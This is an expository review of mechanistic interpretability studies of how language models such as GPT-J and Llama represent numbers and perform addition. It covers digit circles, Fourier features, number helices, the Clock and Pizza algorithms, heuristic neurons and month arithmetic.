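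They then trained a separate probe for each digit, which maps an activation onto a circle with ten evenly spaced positions. The probes recovered every digit of an unseen number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for base 5 digits were right 67% and 72% of the time, and those for every other base they tried stayed below 20%. A probe that mapped the whole number onto a single large circle almost never recovered the exact value.

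To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it sums like "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which adds 5 to that digit. Rotating the tens circle should change the answer to 325. The model gave the exact intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, though about half of its answers were close. Shifting the representation along a line instead, adjusted to aim for a particular number, succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore have some effect on the answer, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that they may not be the only representation of the number.

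Zhou, Fu and colleagues described numbers with waves in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% right. They converted the output of each attention layer and each MLP into scores for the possible answers. For this question, some components raised the scores of all numbers near the correct answer, 108. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the scores of even numbers.

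A Fourier transform rewrites such a list of scores as a sum of waves. Waves with long periods (low frequencies) form a broad hump around the answer, which gives its rough size. The strongest waves with short periods (high frequencies) had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Each of these fits a whole number of times into 10, so the sum of these waves depends only on a number's last digit. In the example, the five largest waves were enough to give 108 the highest score, because the long waves raised the scores of numbers near 108 and the short ones raised 108 above its neighbours.

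Zhou and colleagues tested these roles by filtering waves out of the components' outputs. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLPs mainly supply the size of the answer, and the attention layers mainly supply the remainder. Removing the long waves from the MLPs left the model off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but it still got the last digit right. Removing the short waves from attention left it off by less than 6. Removing short waves from the MLPs alone did almost no harm, but removing them from both parts did far more harm than removing them from attention alone, so the MLPs also carry information about remainders.

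The short waves come from training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on addition from scratch, it developed no short waves, reached only 94.4% accuracy and was often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from scratch, but 100% when they gave it fixed token embeddings from a pre-trained model. GPT-J, given four worked examples and no fine-tuning, showed sparse, wave-like scores, and 93% of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10.

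Digit circles and waves are so similar that Levy and Geva's experiments can't show which of them a model has. The circle for the units digit is a Fourier feature of period 10. The circle for the tens digit moves in steps, with all the numbers from 20 to 29 at 72°, while a cycle of period 100 moves steadily from 72° at 20 to 104.4° at 29. But Levy and Geva's probe could read the tens digit from the smooth cycle as well. If that cycle is turned back by 16.2°, every number is within 16.2° of the position for its tens digit. Those positions are 36° apart, so the nearest one is always the right digit. A half turn also adds or subtracts 50 on both the stepped circle and the smooth cycle.

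### One line and four circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) combined the line and the waves in one formula. They tested GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B (another open-weight model from EleutherAI) on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of these right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They began with GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer, for 360 consecutive integers. A Fourier transform showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component rose almost in a straight line up to 99 and then jumped at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. They therefore limited the formula to numbers below 100:

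helix(*a*) = **C** · **B**(*a*)

**B**(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

**B**(*a*) is a list of nine numbers calculated from *a* alone. **C** is a matrix whose nine columns are directions in the residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions in these models. The formula predicts that the model's vector for *a* is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the corresponding entry in **B**(*a*).

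For *a* = 27, the linear entry is 27. On the cycle of period 2, 27 is thirteen full turns and a half, so it sits at 180°. It is 2 past a multiple of 5, which puts it at 144° on the cycle of period 5, and 7 past a multiple of 10, which puts it at 252° on the cycle of period 10. On the cycle of period 100 it sits at 97.2°. Taking cosines and sines gives

**B**(27) = [27, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.13, 0.99]

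The next table compares 27 with 28, its neighbour, and with 37, which has the same last digit. Each pair in the table is a cosine and a sine.

| Part of **B** | 27 | 28 | 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27 | 28 | 37 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 100 | (−0.13, 0.99) | (−0.19, 0.98) | (−0.68, 0.73) |

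Going from 27 to 28 changes the short cycles a lot and the cycle of period 100 very little. Going from 27 to 37 changes only the linear part and the cycle of period 100.

One circle combined with a straight line gives an ordinary helix, like a corkscrew. Kantamneni and Tegmark use four periods, so four circles share the same line, and they call the result a generalized helix. It spans eight dimensions rather than nine because the sine for period 2 is zero for every integer.

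The choice of periods is partly a judgement. Kantamneni and Tegmark distrusted the long periods in their transform, and chose 100 because it was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 also disappeared when they added a 361st integer, because the transform of an odd number of points contains no wave of exactly that period. They call this sensitivity a limitation and rely on later experiments to show that period 2 matters. Feucht and colleagues also reliably recovered periods of 20 and 50 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the list of four periods is probably incomplete.

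### Fitting the helix and patching it in

To fit the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded the residual stream at the token for *a* in each layer and reduced it to 100 principal components. They then used linear regression to find the coefficients that best map **B**(*a*) to those 100 values, and converted the result back to the full space. They repeated this for every combination of one to four periods.

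The test uses activation patching with a vector computed from the formula. Suppose the model is solving 64 + 15. The experimenter replaces its vector at "64" with helix(27) and measures how much the score rises for 42, the answer to 27 + 15. The replacement discards everything else in the original vector, so a large increase means that the formula preserves what the model needs. Each result is an average over 100 such pairs of problems, all of which the model can solve.

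They compared the helix with four alternatives. The first is the model's real vector for 27, which shows roughly how large the effect can be. The second keeps only that vector's first nine principal components. The third uses the circles without the linear term, and the fourth is a polynomial with terms from *a* to *a*⁹. A straight line is a special case of this polynomial, so it could not fit better. The table gives GPT-J's increase in score at the best layer for each of six tasks.

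| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

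For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the real vector, while the polynomial achieves only 37%. Dropping the linear term reduces the effect only slightly, so most of the useful information is in the circles. The helix can also outperform the first nine principal components, even though those come from the model's own activations. One possible reason is that the cycles with short periods tend to be the smallest in the fitted helix, so the first nine components may leave out some of the information about the last digit.

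The helix does worse than principal components on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. For division, the polynomial's smooth curve explains the result as well as the helix does. In the equation, the model only has to copy the number, yet both the helix and the principal components do much worse than the real vector, so the token must hold other information about which number it is. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models use the helix for addition, and that other tasks may depend on further structure.

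Several checks make it unlikely that the helix is just a flexible formula that would fit anything. It still beat principal components when fitted to 80% of the numbers and tested on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect when patched in. Erasing the helix's directions from GPT-J damaged addition about as much as erasing the whole vector.

They also fitted a helix of period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, then checked where 3, 13, 23 and so on fell. Each landed roughly where the curve predicted, with 93 between 89 and 95. This is better evidence for a curve than the weekday experiments provided, because these numbers were left out of the fit. But the test used only whole numbers, so it doesn't show whether the points between them represent anything in the model.

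Kantamneni and Tegmark also explain why a line alone would not be enough. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. A line can therefore fit the vectors almost perfectly and still be too noisy for exact addition. The next section covers the more disputed question of how GPT-J turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

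### Waves in other models and in ordinary text

The low precision that Zhu and colleagues found seems to be a fault of their probe. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) examined the starting vectors for 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. They trained a probe built from sine and cosine waves on some of the numbers and tested it on others. The probe identified almost all of the test numbers exactly and was consistently better than linear probes.

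The exception is OLMo 2 32B, whose starting vectors show little sign of waves. It still gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, so accurate addition doesn't seem to require waves in the starting vectors. Waves might still form in later layers.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues extended the method to later layers and to numbers in ordinary text, such as dates, recipes and medical records. Their wave-based probes were more than 90% accurate in most cases across six models. A probe trained on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked on most other layers, but not the first and last. When a number was split into several tokens, the probe could also read the preceding token's digits from the last token with 99% accuracy. This stopped working for numbers longer than about three tokens, or a billion and above.

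The experimenters also took problems that models got wrong and moved the activations towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. In the best cases, this fixed 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. The method requires knowing the answer, so it isn't a practical way to correct a model's arithmetic, but it shows that later layers can use the pattern. Models from different families also tend to have the same periods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) investigates why, as a later section discusses.

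### Which quantity a shape belongs to

In arithmetic, almost every quantity depends on others, so a probe for one may be detecting another. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied to address this problem. It separates four claims that people often treat as one when a probe succeeds. A quantity is decodable if the average activations for its values differ by more than chance. It is shaped if those activations follow a particular curve or surface. The shape belongs to the quantity if it is not a by-product of a related quantity. The shape is causally used if disturbing the directions it lies in changes the model's answer.

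They tested 108 quantities in two-digit addition and multiplication, including the numbers themselves, their digits, carries and partial products. Each case combines one quantity, model, task and layer with one of three ways of preparing the activations. To examine the shapes where the model assembles the answer, they took all their measurements at the "=" token just before it, in problems that the model solved correctly. The study doesn't repeat Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, because their table is about the token for *a*.

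Nearly all the quantities could be decoded, and 89% of cases passed without any preparation of the activations. But the directions overlapped heavily. For about 80% of pairs of quantities in addition and 90% in multiplication, the directions were closer together than expected by chance.

To compare shapes, Kumar and colleagues calculated how probable each shape makes the observed activations. They describe a shape by a list of functions of the value, much like **B**(*a*), with a matrix of weights **W** that places it in activation space and random noise around it. Instead of picking the best weights, they averaged over all possible weights, according to a prior distribution p(**W**):

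*Z* = ∫ p(activations | **W**, shape) p(**W**) d**W**

This average penalises unnecessary complexity. A flexible shape can produce many patterns, most of which fit the data poorly, which lowers its average. A shape with five functions therefore scores higher than one with two only if the extra functions improve the fit enough to offset this penalty. To count, a shape also had to be at least 150 times as probable as a baseline, a smooth cubic curve with no cycles.

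The candidate shapes included a line, a circle and a helix with one period. They also included a torus, which combines two circles of different periods, and a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius grows or shrinks with the value. In the 338 comparisons where one shape won clearly enough to pass the strictest checks, that shape was always a ribbon or a torus. Ribbons were typical of quantities with a wide range, such as the numbers being added, while tori were more common for last digits.

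Kumar and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the helix, not a contradiction. That seems right, because the four-period helix was not among the candidates. Removing the line and two of the four circles from that helix leaves a torus. A ribbon may fit best partly because its extra functions capture some of the variation from periods that a one-period helix leaves out. The results are evidence against a single line or circle, but they don't settle which of the richer shapes is correct.

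The calculation 23 × 17 = 391 illustrates how a shape can be inherited. The answer's last digit depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, the product of the units digits. A model might represent this product without separately representing the answer's last digit. Answers ending in 1 come from the products 1, 21 and 81, so their average activation would be a mixture of the averages for those three products. The averages for the ten possible last digits would still differ and may form a neat shape. A probe for the last digit would find that shape, even though it comes from the model's representation of the product.

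To test for this, Kumar and colleagues listed in advance which other quantities each quantity was related to. They then deleted the directions of those related quantities from the activations and fitted the shapes again. They called a shape owned if its advantage over the baseline grew, and inherited if it didn't. Of 1,330 cases, 253 (19%) were owned and the rest were inherited. The last digit in multiplication inherited its shape in all 30 of its cases, as expected from the arithmetic. None of the owned shapes belonged to an answer digit or a carry.

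Kumar and colleagues note two ways these verdicts can be wrong. The deletion can remove directions that belong to the quantity itself, which makes an owned shape look inherited. An inherited shape can also look owned if they left a related quantity off the list. The rule is strict, too, because it counts a shape as inherited if the deletion shrinks its advantage at all, even when the shape is still clearly visible.

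Deleting too much is a serious risk for the number helix because the related quantities of *a* are its own two digits. In a perfect helix, the averages for the units digit vary along the linear direction and the directions for periods 2, 5 and 10, while the averages for the tens digit vary along the linear direction and the directions for period 100. Deleting both sets would erase the whole helix, so a model with a perfect helix for *a* would get the verdict "inherited". That verdict therefore can't distinguish a number helix from separate digit circles. Of the 124 cases for the numbers being added or multiplied, 99 got it.

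To test whether models use these shapes, Kumar and colleagues replaced the part of the activation along each shape's directions with its average. They counted a shape as causally used if this changed the score of the correct answer by at least 0.5 more than the same operation on random directions. Inherited shapes met this threshold about as often as owned ones (42% against 41%), so a model's answer can depend on a shape even if the shape belongs to another quantity. Averaged over all 1,330 cases, accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points, and by 12.6 when they removed everything the probe had found.

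Only 46 of the 1,330 cases met all four criteria, partly because each criterion has its own strict threshold. Of the 46, 17 concern the numbers being added or multiplied. One clear example is the sum of the two tens digits when GPT-J adds. At layer 20, the sum's 19 possible values lie along a ribbon. Deleting the directions for the two digits nearly doubled the ribbon's advantage over the baseline, and replacing the ribbon's directions with their average cut GPT-J's accuracy by 35.5 points.

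## Addition in GPT-J: adding angles or combining rules of thumb

To add 27 and 46, GPT-J represents each number as a point on a helix and has to produce 73 from the two points. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that it does this by adding angles. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that GPT-J and similar models instead combine many rough rules. The idea of adding angles comes from studies of much smaller networks, in which researchers could examine every weight.

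### Clock and Pizza in small networks

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The transformer had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

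The trained network places each number on five circles, which differ in how far one step moves around them. It then combines the positions of the two inputs to get the angle of their sum. The same method works for ordinary last digits on a circle of period 10. On that circle, 27 sits at 252° and 46 at 216°, so the angle-addition formulas give

cos(252° + 216°) = (−0.31)(−0.81) − (−0.95)(−0.59) = −0.31

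sin(252° + 216°) = (−0.95)(−0.81) + (−0.31)(−0.59) = 0.95

The point (−0.31, 0.95) lies at 108°, which is the position of 3, the last digit of 73. The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this point. Candidates ending in 3 score 1, those ending in 2 or 4 score 0.81, and those ending in 8 score −1. This circle can't separate 73 from 63 or 83, so the network adds the scores from several circles, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

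Most of the evidence for this account comes from the network's MLP. Its output weights use only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle, and the activity along each direction closely matches the cosine or sine of the sum's angle. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these cosine and sine terms in the neurons' activity, the network's prediction error fell by 77%, so the rest of the activity was mostly noise. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the error.

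The jump in accuracy also came at the end of a gradual process. The network built the circular mechanism between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Because training penalised large weights, the network then lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the analysis found the sum's angle in the MLP's output but did not show how the neurons produce it. This gap matters because the neurons could produce the angle in more than one way.

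*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the Clock algorithm and described a second method, called Pizza. Pizza starts from the same circles but averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The numbers 27 and 46 are at 252° and 216°, so their midpoint lies in the direction 234°. The midpoint of 1 and 2, whose sum also ends in 3, lies in the opposite direction, at 54°. All pairs whose sum ends in 3 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore has to identify the line and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on, which divides the circle into pairs of opposite slices.

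Ignoring the side requires only absolute values, and two simple neurons can compute an absolute value, one handling the positive part and the other the negative. For any angle *t*, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. At 234° this gives −0.22, and the same formula turned by 45° gives 0.83. Treated as coordinates, these two values give an angle of 105°, which is close enough to 108° to pick out the digit 3.

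Unlike Clock, Pizza cannot use a circle to add two numbers that lie opposite each other on it, because their midpoint is always the centre. On the circle of period 10, for example, 27 lies opposite 42 and 26 lies opposite 41, so both pairs have the same midpoint, although their sums end in 9 and 7. A Pizza network's confidence therefore falls as its two inputs get further apart on a circle, and it needs other circles to handle pairs that are far apart on one. One such network got 32.8% of answers right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

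Zhong and colleagues found Pizza in a network whose attention shares were fixed, so its heads could not help multiply the inputs. When they isolated single circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. As they allowed the attention shares to vary more, networks switched from Pizza to Clock. Most of their networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy had circular number vectors, and at most 12% of the deeper ones did.

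Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute whether the two methods are different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouping neurons by frequency and looking at the inputs to each group. In the supposed Clock network, two principal components captured more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed a filled disc, as expected if the network simply added the two vectors. The researchers conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". Others still use the name, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) treats Clock as the established mechanism in these networks.

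The disagreement is about what happens before the neurons fire. Clock and Pizza both end with the angle of the sum, so finding that angle in a larger model doesn't show which one the model uses.

### Following the sum through GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds in four steps. It first represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own tokens. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copy both helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a third helix, for *a* + *b*, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

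They first tested whether the third helix exists. They took the formula they had fitted to single numbers, applied it to the sum, and patched the resulting vector into the last token. At some layers, the nine terms of helix(*a* + *b*) restored the right answer better than the first 27 principal components of the model's own activations. This is strong evidence that GPT-J represents the sum in the same form as the two numbers being added.

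Kantamneni and Tegmark next looked for the components that build the helix. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and patching only the 20 most important ones at the last token had 84% of the effect of patching them all. To sort these heads, they used path patching, which separates a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through later components. They also checked which helices could replace each head's output.

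| Type of head | Number | Layers | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the inputs | 11 | Mostly 9–14 | The two numbers | Helices for *a* and *b*, for later MLPs |
| Mixed | 4 | 15–18 | The two numbers and the last token | All three helices, for later MLPs |
| Outputs the sum | 5 | Mostly 24–26 | The last token | The helix for *a* + *b*, straight to the output |

Replacing the outputs of all 20 heads with the helices for each head's type kept almost 80% of the heads' effect. Only the four mixed heads could be helping to compute the sum, so the MLPs must do most of that computation.

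Eleven of the 28 MLPs, those in layers 14 to 27 except 15, 24 and 25, were enough to reproduce 95% of the effect of all 28. From layer 14 to layer 18, helix(*a* + *b*) fit the MLPs' outputs steadily better, and most of their effect on the answer passed through later layers. From layer 19, the fit got worse and the MLPs affected the answer more directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret this as the point where GPT-J stops computing the sum and starts using it to produce the answer.

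They then looked at single neurons. GPT-J has about 459,000, and using gradients to estimate each one's importance, they kept the top 1% (4,587 neurons) and set the rest to their averages. The model still got 80% of the problems right. For each of these neurons, they modelled the input it receives before its nonlinear step:

*N*(*a*, *b*) = Σ_*t* [ *c*_*t* *t* + Σ_*T* *c*_*Tt* cos(2π(*t* − *d*_*Tt*)/*T*) ]

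Here *t* stands in turn for *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, and *T* for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In this formula, a neuron responds to a mixture of straight lines and waves in the two numbers and their sum. The fit uses only 27 coefficients per neuron to describe 10,000 sums. Neurons whose inputs depended mainly on *a* and *b* tended to be in earlier MLPs than those whose inputs depended mainly on *a* + *b*.

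When the fitted values replaced the real inputs to these neurons, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. So these neurons respond mostly to the helices, but the formula leaves out a sizeable part of their input. The lost performance could be due to noise in the fits, further periods, or something that isn't a helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge the largest gap in their evidence. They show that helices for *a* and *b* go into the middle MLPs and that a helix for *a* + *b* comes out, but they could not isolate the multiplication in between. They suspect that GPT-J uses the angle-addition formulas, but Pizza would produce the same output. They also accept that Clock might be one of several methods working together. "Clock" is therefore partly a guess about the middle step. One could test this guess by checking whether GPT-J is less confident when its two inputs lie opposite each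 other on an important circle, as it should be if it uses Pizza.

The case is also weaker outside GPT-J. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching in helix(*a* + *b*) had less effect than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, even though the helix for *a* worked well. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama uses additional methods, perhaps because it has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. They also note that some neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B look unlike any they saw in GPT-J.

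### Neurons that vote for the answer

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, focusing on Llama 3 8B. They used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four arithmetic operations and numbers from 0 to 300. They also started by finding the components that matter, and found a similar route. In Llama 3 8B, a few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLPs from about layer 16 on produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, but multiplication needed 20.

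In each of those later MLPs, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) produced nearly all of the MLP's effect on the answer. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each neuron fires for every pair of inputs, and many of the plots showed simple shapes such as bands, stripes and grids. They also checked which answers each neuron's output vector makes more likely. From this they defined five kinds of rule, which they call heuristics.

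| Rule | The neuron responds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval | Answers from 240 to 270; favours 250 to 259 |
| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a given remainder | Either number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits match | The answer has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | Both inputs are the same | In subtraction, favours 0 |
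| Several results | The answer is one of a few values | In division, favours 4, 5 and 7 |

The model answers 226 − 68 by combining several rules, none of which gives the answer alone. One neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, and others raise the scores of numbers with particular last digits or remainders. Each slightly raises the score of 158, which ends up with the highest score because it gets the most of these increases. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are independent and their order doesn't matter.

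Under an automatic test, a neuron counted as following a rule if at least 60% of the prompts the rule covers were also among the prompts on which the neuron was most active, with both lists the same length. A neuron could follow several rules, and 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one.

The plots show that many neurons are selective, but the 91% figure doesn't measure how many, because the criteria for matching a rule were loose. The templates included many overlapping ranges and eleven divisors, and up to 40% of a neuron's top prompts could break the rule. For rules that favour answers directly, the classification also multiplied the neuron's activity by how strongly its output favours the correct answer. A neuron that fired equally on every prompt, but whose output favoured answers from 250 to 259, would therefore be classified as detecting answers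 in that range.

Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the rules matter. In the first, they switched off every neuron that followed one rule, then compared accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers with accuracy on other prompts. Accuracy on the covered prompts fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on the other prompts. The researchers attribute the remaining accuracy to the other rules that apply to each prompt, and to neurons that fail to fire on some of the prompts they should cover.

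In the second experiment, the researchers took a single prompt, listed the rules that apply to it, and switched off the neurons that follow those rules most closely. In all four models, this hurt performance far more than switching off the same number of neurons that follow rules that don't apply. The result is better evidence than the classification, because the researchers used the rules to predict which neurons each problem would need.

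To find out why Llama 3 8B still makes mistakes, they compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was a little lower on the problems it got wrong. Those problems had slightly more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of rules doesn't seem to be the cause. With so few problems and such a small difference, the weaker support explains only part of the failures.

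Finally, they followed the neurons through the training of Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released intermediate versions. The final set of rules built up gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000. At each stage, the neurons that would survive to the end already supplied an average of 79% of the total contribution from rule-following neurons. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer cut accuracy to almost zero throughout. They found no sign that one method replaced another, as happened when Nanda and colleagues' network replaced its memorised answers. But they would have missed any change before step 23,000, and even the finished model got only 30% of additions right in this range of numbers.

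### One mechanism at two levels

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The small network of Nanda and colleagues learned a general algorithm for adding, yet its individual neurons also look like pattern detectors, and 433 of the 512 each follow waves of a single frequency. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes groups of neurons in both Clock and Pizza networks that raise the scores of answers spaced at regular intervals, such as roughly every fourth number. Combining the groups singles out one answer, much as remainders for several divisors can identify a number. This algorithm is also a combination of rough rules, so finding such neurons in a language model can't show that it has no algorithm.

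A helix can also produce the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. Suppose a neuron takes as input one of the helix's cosines, which peaks when the sum is 73, and fires only when that cosine is above 0.9. If the cosine has a period of 10, the neuron fires for every sum ending in 3, which looks like a digit-pattern rule. If the period is 100, the neuron fires for sums from 66 to 80 and from 166 to 180, which looks like a range rule.

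The rule-of-thumb account explains how GPT-J turns the sum into an answer better than it explains how GPT-J computes the sum. A neuron that responds to "answers between 150 and 180" must already receive information about the answer, and calling it a rule of thumb doesn't explain where that information came from. Some of it is easy to get, because adding the linear parts of two helices gives the rough size of the sum without any multiplication. The exact last digit is harder, and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that produces it either, so neither group has shown how GPT-J computes it.

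Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that fall into groups by period. Each neuron on its own looks like one of the remainder rules, but the neurons in a group together write the angle of the sum. This supports the view that adding angles and combining rules of thumb are descriptions of the same mechanism at different levels, at least in that model.

Some of the disagreement remains. Nikankin and colleagues define an algorithm as robust and working for any input, and they count Llama 3 8B's mistakes as evidence against one. But an algorithm that uses slightly inaccurate angles would also make mistakes, and Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions right. Their better argument is that the rules miss some of the inputs they should cover. For example, a neuron may fire for most even first numbers but not for 226, which no clean formula would predict. The helix fits lose a quarter of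 GPT-J's performance, and irregularities like this could account for some of that loss.

The evidence on GPT-J also comes from different conditions. It got 80.5% of sums right when the numbers were below 100 and the prompt told it to output only a number, but 23% when the numbers went up to 300 and the prompt had no instruction. Nikankin and colleagues tested only problems that GPT-J solved, but most of those in their range involve three-digit numbers, which it seems to represent differently from smaller ones. Their main evidence comes from Llama 3 8B, while the evidence for adding angles is strongest in GPT-J, so each group may be largely right about the model it studied most.

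### What the mistakes reveal

Misreading an angle should produce different wrong answers from failing to carry a digit. When GPT-J gives a wrong number for a sum below 200, it is exactly 10 too low 46% of the time and exactly 10 too high 28% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark rejected the explanation that GPT-J forgets to carry, as in answering 63 to 27 + 46, because they found that answers were no more likely to be 10 too low when the problem required a carry.

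"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" attributes GPT-J's errors to the last stage of the calculation. The model's scores for the possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so 63 and 83 also get high scores when the answer is 73. The scores also fall slightly as the numbers grow, which favours 63 over 83. This fits a model that reads the answer's last digit well and its size less well. It is also consistent with the rules-of-thumb account, because neurons that vote for last digits would make the same errors if the votes for the tens digit were weak.

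*The Shape of Addition* (2026) takes a similar approach to sums of several numbers. Its two-dimensional map of a model's activations shows ten regions, one for each digit the model can write next, and the errors gather between them. This suggests that many mistakes are near misses in a continuous space, but the map alone doesn't prove it, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances.

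The follow-up paper *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether three Llama models use the same mechanism when a calculation is written as symbols, Python code or a word problem. Linear probes could first read the answer reliably at about the same layer in all three formats. That would fit either a shared algorithm or a shared set of rules.

A general procedure for addition should also work on numbers longer than those in training. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a version of Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on arithmetic. Probes could read the last digit of each input from the model's activations, but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. Improving these periodic representations did not stop accuracy from collapsing on numbers with more digits than those in training. This result counts against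 the idea that circles automatically give a model a general method of adding. It doesn't settle whether the addition itself fails, because the model also has to represent numbers longer than any it was trained to add.

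## Months and weekdays: Llama adds in base 10 first

Llama 3.1 8B stores months on a ring, but Feucht and colleagues found that it uses ordinary addition to answer questions such as "six months after August." It adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Calendar questions are a good test of whether a model calculates with the shape in which it stores a quantity, because months have their own cycle. If Llama answered by turning halfway around the ring, its intermediate results would repeat every 12. If it added 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers, they would repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the model would hold the number 14 at some point.

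### Errors past the end of the cycle

The researchers asked Llama to add steps of up to two full cycles to months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. The model was accurate for steps within one cycle but got only 65% to 71% right over the whole range. It got 97% right when adding two numbers from 1 to 100.

| Task | Steps within one cycle | Answer comes before the cycle ends | Answer comes after the cycle ends |
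|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 100% | 61% |

The last two columns cover steps of up to two cycles. If Llama added months by moving around a ring, "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January", because a ring has no end. Longer steps pass the end of the year more often, so step length must explain part of the gap in accuracy. But even for steps of 1 to 12 months, the model correctly answered all 66 questions that stay within the year and only about two-thirds of the 78 that pass its end.

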